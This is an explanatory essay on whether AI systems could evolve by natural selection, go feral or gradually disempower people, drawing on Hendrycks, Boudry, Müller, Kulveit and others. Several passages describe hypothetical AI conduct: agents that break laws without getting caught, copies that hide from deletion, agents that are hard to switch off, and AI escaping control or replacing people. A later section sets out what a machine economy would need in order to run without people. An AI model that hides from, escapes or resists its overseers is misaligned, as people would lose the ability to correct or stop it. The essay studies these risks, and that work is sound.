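For natural selection to happen, the members of a population must differ, new members must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in 1970, and none of them requires DNA or even life.

Small differences in copying rates compound quickly. Suppose two versions of a program are equally common, and one leaves 10% more copies each round. After 50 rounds, it outnumbers the other by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1. This happens even if it has no goal of spreading and is no better at anything else.

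Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies customise agents for different jobs, so agents vary. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, so new agents resemble old ones. Users adopt some agents much more than others. Selection can occur even if products don't reproduce themselves. For example, people abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as Chrome.

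Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also make money illegally, so other companies are likely to copy it. A company will also hesitate to switch off an agent if doing so would stop the payroll. Agents that are hard to remove could therefore become common without anyone wanting them to. Careful developers can't prevent this by themselves if careless ones take their customers.

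But the three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs and musical genres, neither of which has put people at risk of being replaced. He points out that car designs aren't agents, and that many evolving things can't exist without people. Whether selection is dangerous therefore depends on which traits it favors and what it acts on.

### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but reject Hendrycks's conclusion that selection will make AI selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, but for many breeds, people chose obedient animals and often killed aggressive ones, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. They think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only when people aren't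 doing the selecting.

One way to distinguish domesticated animals from feral ones is by who controls their reproduction. AI is still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to train, release and retire. Human control doesn't make AI safe, since people also breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply. A company that chooses a safer but weaker agent may lose to one that doesn't, so its managers have less choice than they seem to. If they always have to pick the most competitive agent, their choices have the same effect as natural selection.

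Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. This is a good reply to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it is less reassuring about AI. Everyone notices a plane crash, while an AI agent that hides its mistakes may appear to make none. Boudry and Friederich themselves list AI's opacity and huge range of uses as important differences from aviation.

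In the copying example, breeders can reverse the faster-spreading program's advantage by deleting a tenth of its copies each round. Its numbers relative to the slower program are then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, each round, so it slowly becomes rarer. But deletion also favours copies that avoid it. Suppose people delete half of all unauthorised copies each round, but one copy in a million has an inherited change that hides it. The hidden type doubles relative to the visible type each round, so after 20 rounds the two are about equally common. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

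In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in a leading American journal that any imperfect control of AI reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape that control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They also see a problem with comparing AI to farm animals, because farmers mostly bred for traits that don't help an animal get away, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might. An AI system could do harm without being cleverer than people, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

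Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this danger is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even careful breeders have to judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. Given what is at stake, they would rather regulate now than wait for certainty.

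### When breeding becomes natural selection

Breeding becomes natural selection when people no longer decide which copies survive, and this can happen gradually. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call them only partly domesticated. Domestication can leave animals and plants badly suited to the wild, but the biology review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that some return anyway.

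A feral AI population would need to copy itself without permission, pass on useful differences and find its own computers. The agents in the replication experiments copied themselves, but only on machines that researchers had provided or made easy to enter, and the experiments didn't run for generations with inherited differences. AIDE², the research agent that rewrote its own code, kept useful changes, but people had set the rule for which ones to keep. Müller and colleagues agree that the copying seen so far didn't result from evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

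In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's large AI systems as having "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, but the systems don't have offspring that compete with one another. He gives transmissible cancers as a biological example of breaking away. A tumour that began in one dog long ago now spreads from dog to dog and evolves as its own lineage.

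AI designs borrow heavily from one another, and researchers disagree about what this means. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing tangles the lines of descent, which weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes a more worrying comparison to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated species. An AI system might similarly work out what it needs to survive and add the code. Both points can be true, since borrowing would make evolution less Darwinian and also faster.

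Rainey also considers a future in which neither people nor AI replaces the other. If children inherited AI systems as a necessary part of growing up, people and their AI might begin to evolve as a unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. The comparison is somewhat worrying because mitochondria, which descend from one of those microbes, can no longer live alone.

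Regulators would need a way to tell how close a system is to escaping human control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable limits that cover both a model and the whole system around it. The original proposal, summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, includes controlling replication and treating model variants like genetic material. Such controls would do little about open models that people have already downloaded.

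### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI system reproducing or trying to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this possibility roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people.
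3. As AI takes over the work, these institutions will need people less, and people will find them harder to steer.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that grows rich from AI can buy political influence, for example.
6. People could eventually become unable to affect what happens, or even to secure what they need to live.

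Cafés make coffee for people who can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If wages become a tiny share of income, as they do in some economic models of full automation, businesses will have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Governments depend on people in more ways than businesses do.

| What governments need | How this protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
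| Taxes | Governments have a reason to educate workers and keep them productive | Most revenue could come from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Machines could watch crowds and fight |
| Officials and judges | They use judgement when they apply the rules | AI could write, interpret and apply the rules |

The nearest real example is a state funded mainly by oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without depending much on taxpayers.

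This evidence is mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil. In a 2011 study covering many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that resource wealth didn't generally make countries more authoritarian. Being needed for their labour hasn't always protected people, either, since slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. After the Black Death made workers scarce, peasants in much of western Europe gained freedom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tightened serfdom.

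Votes are a more direct protection. Retired people have plenty of political influence in most democracies, although governments don't need their work. But they vote alongside workers who have parents and expect to grow old, and human officials carry out the result. If machines ran government offices and the army, elections would protect people only if those machines obeyed the winner and not a loser who refused to leave office.

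Property could protect people too, since owners don't have to work. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year, and people own 90% of it and spend half of what they earn from it. The other 10% belongs to companies that AI systems run and no human owns, which reinvest everything they earn. People's wealth grows by 5% a year and the companies' by 10%, so the two are equal after about 47 years. By then people are about ten times richer, but their share of all capital has fallen to half and is still shrinking.

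Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change "relative disempowerment". The disempowerment becomes absolute if machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live. In the example, a law requiring every company to have human owners would prevent both kinds, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such laws would last, because companies would lobby against them and rival countries might not adopt them.

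They also warn that solving one problem can make another worse. If people live on payments from the government, the government has more power over them at a time when it needs them less. A constitutional right to the payments, or direct ownership of shares, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

AI might also strengthen citizens. An assistant could read a thousand-page bill for every voter, explain who gains from it and help people organise against it. Today only large companies and wealthy groups can pay for much of this work. The benefit depends on the assistant serving its user's interests rather than those of the company that supplies it, which may have a stake in the same bill.

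*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. It may be interrupted, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote, strike, sue or block data centres for years. Some of this would slow the technology down if they acted while those methods still worked.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect people's bargaining power to fall if machines can do nearly all work. Their argument that people could lose all influence is weaker, because it requires every protection to fail in every country and never recover. But they explain why the protections might fail together, which makes the risk larger than if each failed independently.

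### What machines would need to carry on alone

An AI system with access to weapons could do terrible damage while it still depended on people, even though its own power and spare parts would then run out. The dependence that Samuel Butler noticed therefore protects people from a system that plans ahead, but not from a reckless one. Even a system that plans ahead might wait until it could manage alone, or keep enough people at work to supply it.

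Machines could also displace people without meaning them harm. Hendrycks compares this with gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because people use their land for other things, although hardly anyone wants to hurt them. For displacement to end with no people left, the machines' economy would have to keep going without human labour.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't take over from humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. This is about right as a condition for replacing us, because machines that needed us to replicate would eventually die out without us, like a virus that had killed its last host. But machines could be dangerous without meeting this condition, just as viruses can kill the hosts they need to replicate.

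*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, described what complete replication might involve. Rockets would deliver a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes to the Moon. Using solar power, its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract materials, make parts and assemble a second factory in about a year.

The engineers used "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that a factory can meet. They thought a lunar factory could make most of its own mass, but 4% to 10% might still have to come from Earth. They called these imports, which included electronics and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because the factory would need them in small amounts and couldn't make them.

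Importing even a few per cent of each factory soon adds up. If the number of factories doubles every year, starting from one, the tenth doubling adds 512 of them. At 4 tonnes of imports each, that year's growth needs about 2,000 tonnes of the parts that are most difficult to make. Without these imports, the growth would stop.

Machines on Earth would have an easier start, because they could take over mines, factories and warehouses that people had already built, but they would still need to keep these running.

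| Need | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Move wafers around the factory and carry out most production steps | Build, install and repair the production equipment |
| Power | Balance supply and demand; run solar farms for long periods | Mend lines, replace transformers, build new plants |
| Materials | Drive trucks and trains at some large mines | Maintain the vehicles; handle most smaller mines |
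| Repair | Detect many faults and swap some standard parts | Nearly all work in awkward or unfamiliar places |

Chips would probably be the hardest thing for machines to make without people. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from one Dutch company, ASML. Each has around 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. A machine economy would need those suppliers and the firms that supply them, or simpler chips that it could make with fewer suppliers. It would also have to start production before too many existing chips failed. If a tenth of all AI chips failed each year without being replaced, half would be gone within seven years.

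Robots already help make robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used them this way for more than two decades, in a factory that can run for weeks with nobody inside. But people bring in the parts and maintain the plant. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, compared with roughly 3.5 billion human workers. Most of these robots repeat a few movements in a place that people arranged for them.

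A self-sufficient machine economy may still be possible. Grass builds copies of itself from air, water, soil and sunlight, so physics allows something of the kind. Better AI could speed up the design of robots and simplify the chips. Companies have commercial reasons to automate each step in the tables above, even if nobody wants machines to manage without people. The last steps may take much longer to automate than the first because repair work is so varied, and a supply chain that is 99% automated still stops if people stop doing the other 1%.

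### Would it be bad?

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they could produce things that copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that small groups might be able to use these technologies without rare materials or large factories.

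Joy proposed giving up some research altogether, citing the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons programme. The example supports him only partly, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons but secretly kept making them. AI research also has many more peaceful uses than weapons research does, so giving it up would mean losing much more. Joy knew that verification would be difficult, but thought the alternative was worse.

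Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to much the same future. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit our culture instead of our genes. Parents expect their children to outlive them and do things they can't, and Moravec thought people could feel the same way about machines. He also expected some people to join the machines by transferring their minds into computers.

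The comparison with children leaves out how the older generation dies. Children don't usually cause their parents' deaths, and a generation that dies of old age hasn't suffered the same wrong as one that its successors starved. Transferring minds to computers would answer this objection only for people who chose it, and only if the program was the same person and not a copy.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. His argument has four steps: humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they will then build something far more intelligent than people, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He suggests that people can choose to see these beings as their offspring and be proud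 of them.

The first step is probably the strongest, since governments haven't even agreed on a way to verify a pause. The last step is more doubtful, because the most intelligent people don't usually run countries, and intelligence helps less when others control the power supply. Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be bad, and when and how it happened would still matter, as they do with a person's death.

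Hendrycks objects that people who welcome succession tend to confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and a tendency to favour their own kind, and it keeps animals in wasteful arms races that could continue among machines. He adds that even someone who wants a vast machine civilisation should be patient, because a delay matters very little on a cosmic scale and a rushed mistake could ruin everything that would have followed.

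How good a world of machines would be depends largely on whether they would have experiences. If they felt nothing, their world would contain no happiness, however much they built. George Eliot's narrator imagined such a world in 1879, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later compared it to a Disneyland with no children. Someone who values knowledge or complexity for its own sake might still see something good in it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher whom Hendrycks quotes, finds comfort in being a small part of the universe's movement towards greater complexity. But most people who care about the future want there to be someone in it whose life goes well.

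If machines did have experiences, their lives could matter as much as ours, and there might be far more of them. Someone who judges outcomes only by total happiness could then prefer a trillion contented machines to eight billion people. But that gives little reason to get rid of the people, since a world with both would have nearly as much happiness and would wrong far fewer of those already alive. The case for replacement would have to be that machines could make better use of people's small share of land and energy, and few people would accept that a happier family could take their house for the same reason.

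Those who would call replacement a catastrophe even if the machines flourished usually argue that people would lose their lives, their plans and any say in what comes next. Kulveit and colleagues go further and count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if people stay comfortable, though someone who cares only about comfort would disagree.

Nobody has a reliable test for machine experience. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. A machine's statements about its own experience are poor evidence, because models learn from what people have written about human feelings. If people let machines replace them and the machines felt nothing, there might be nobody left who could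 discover the mistake.
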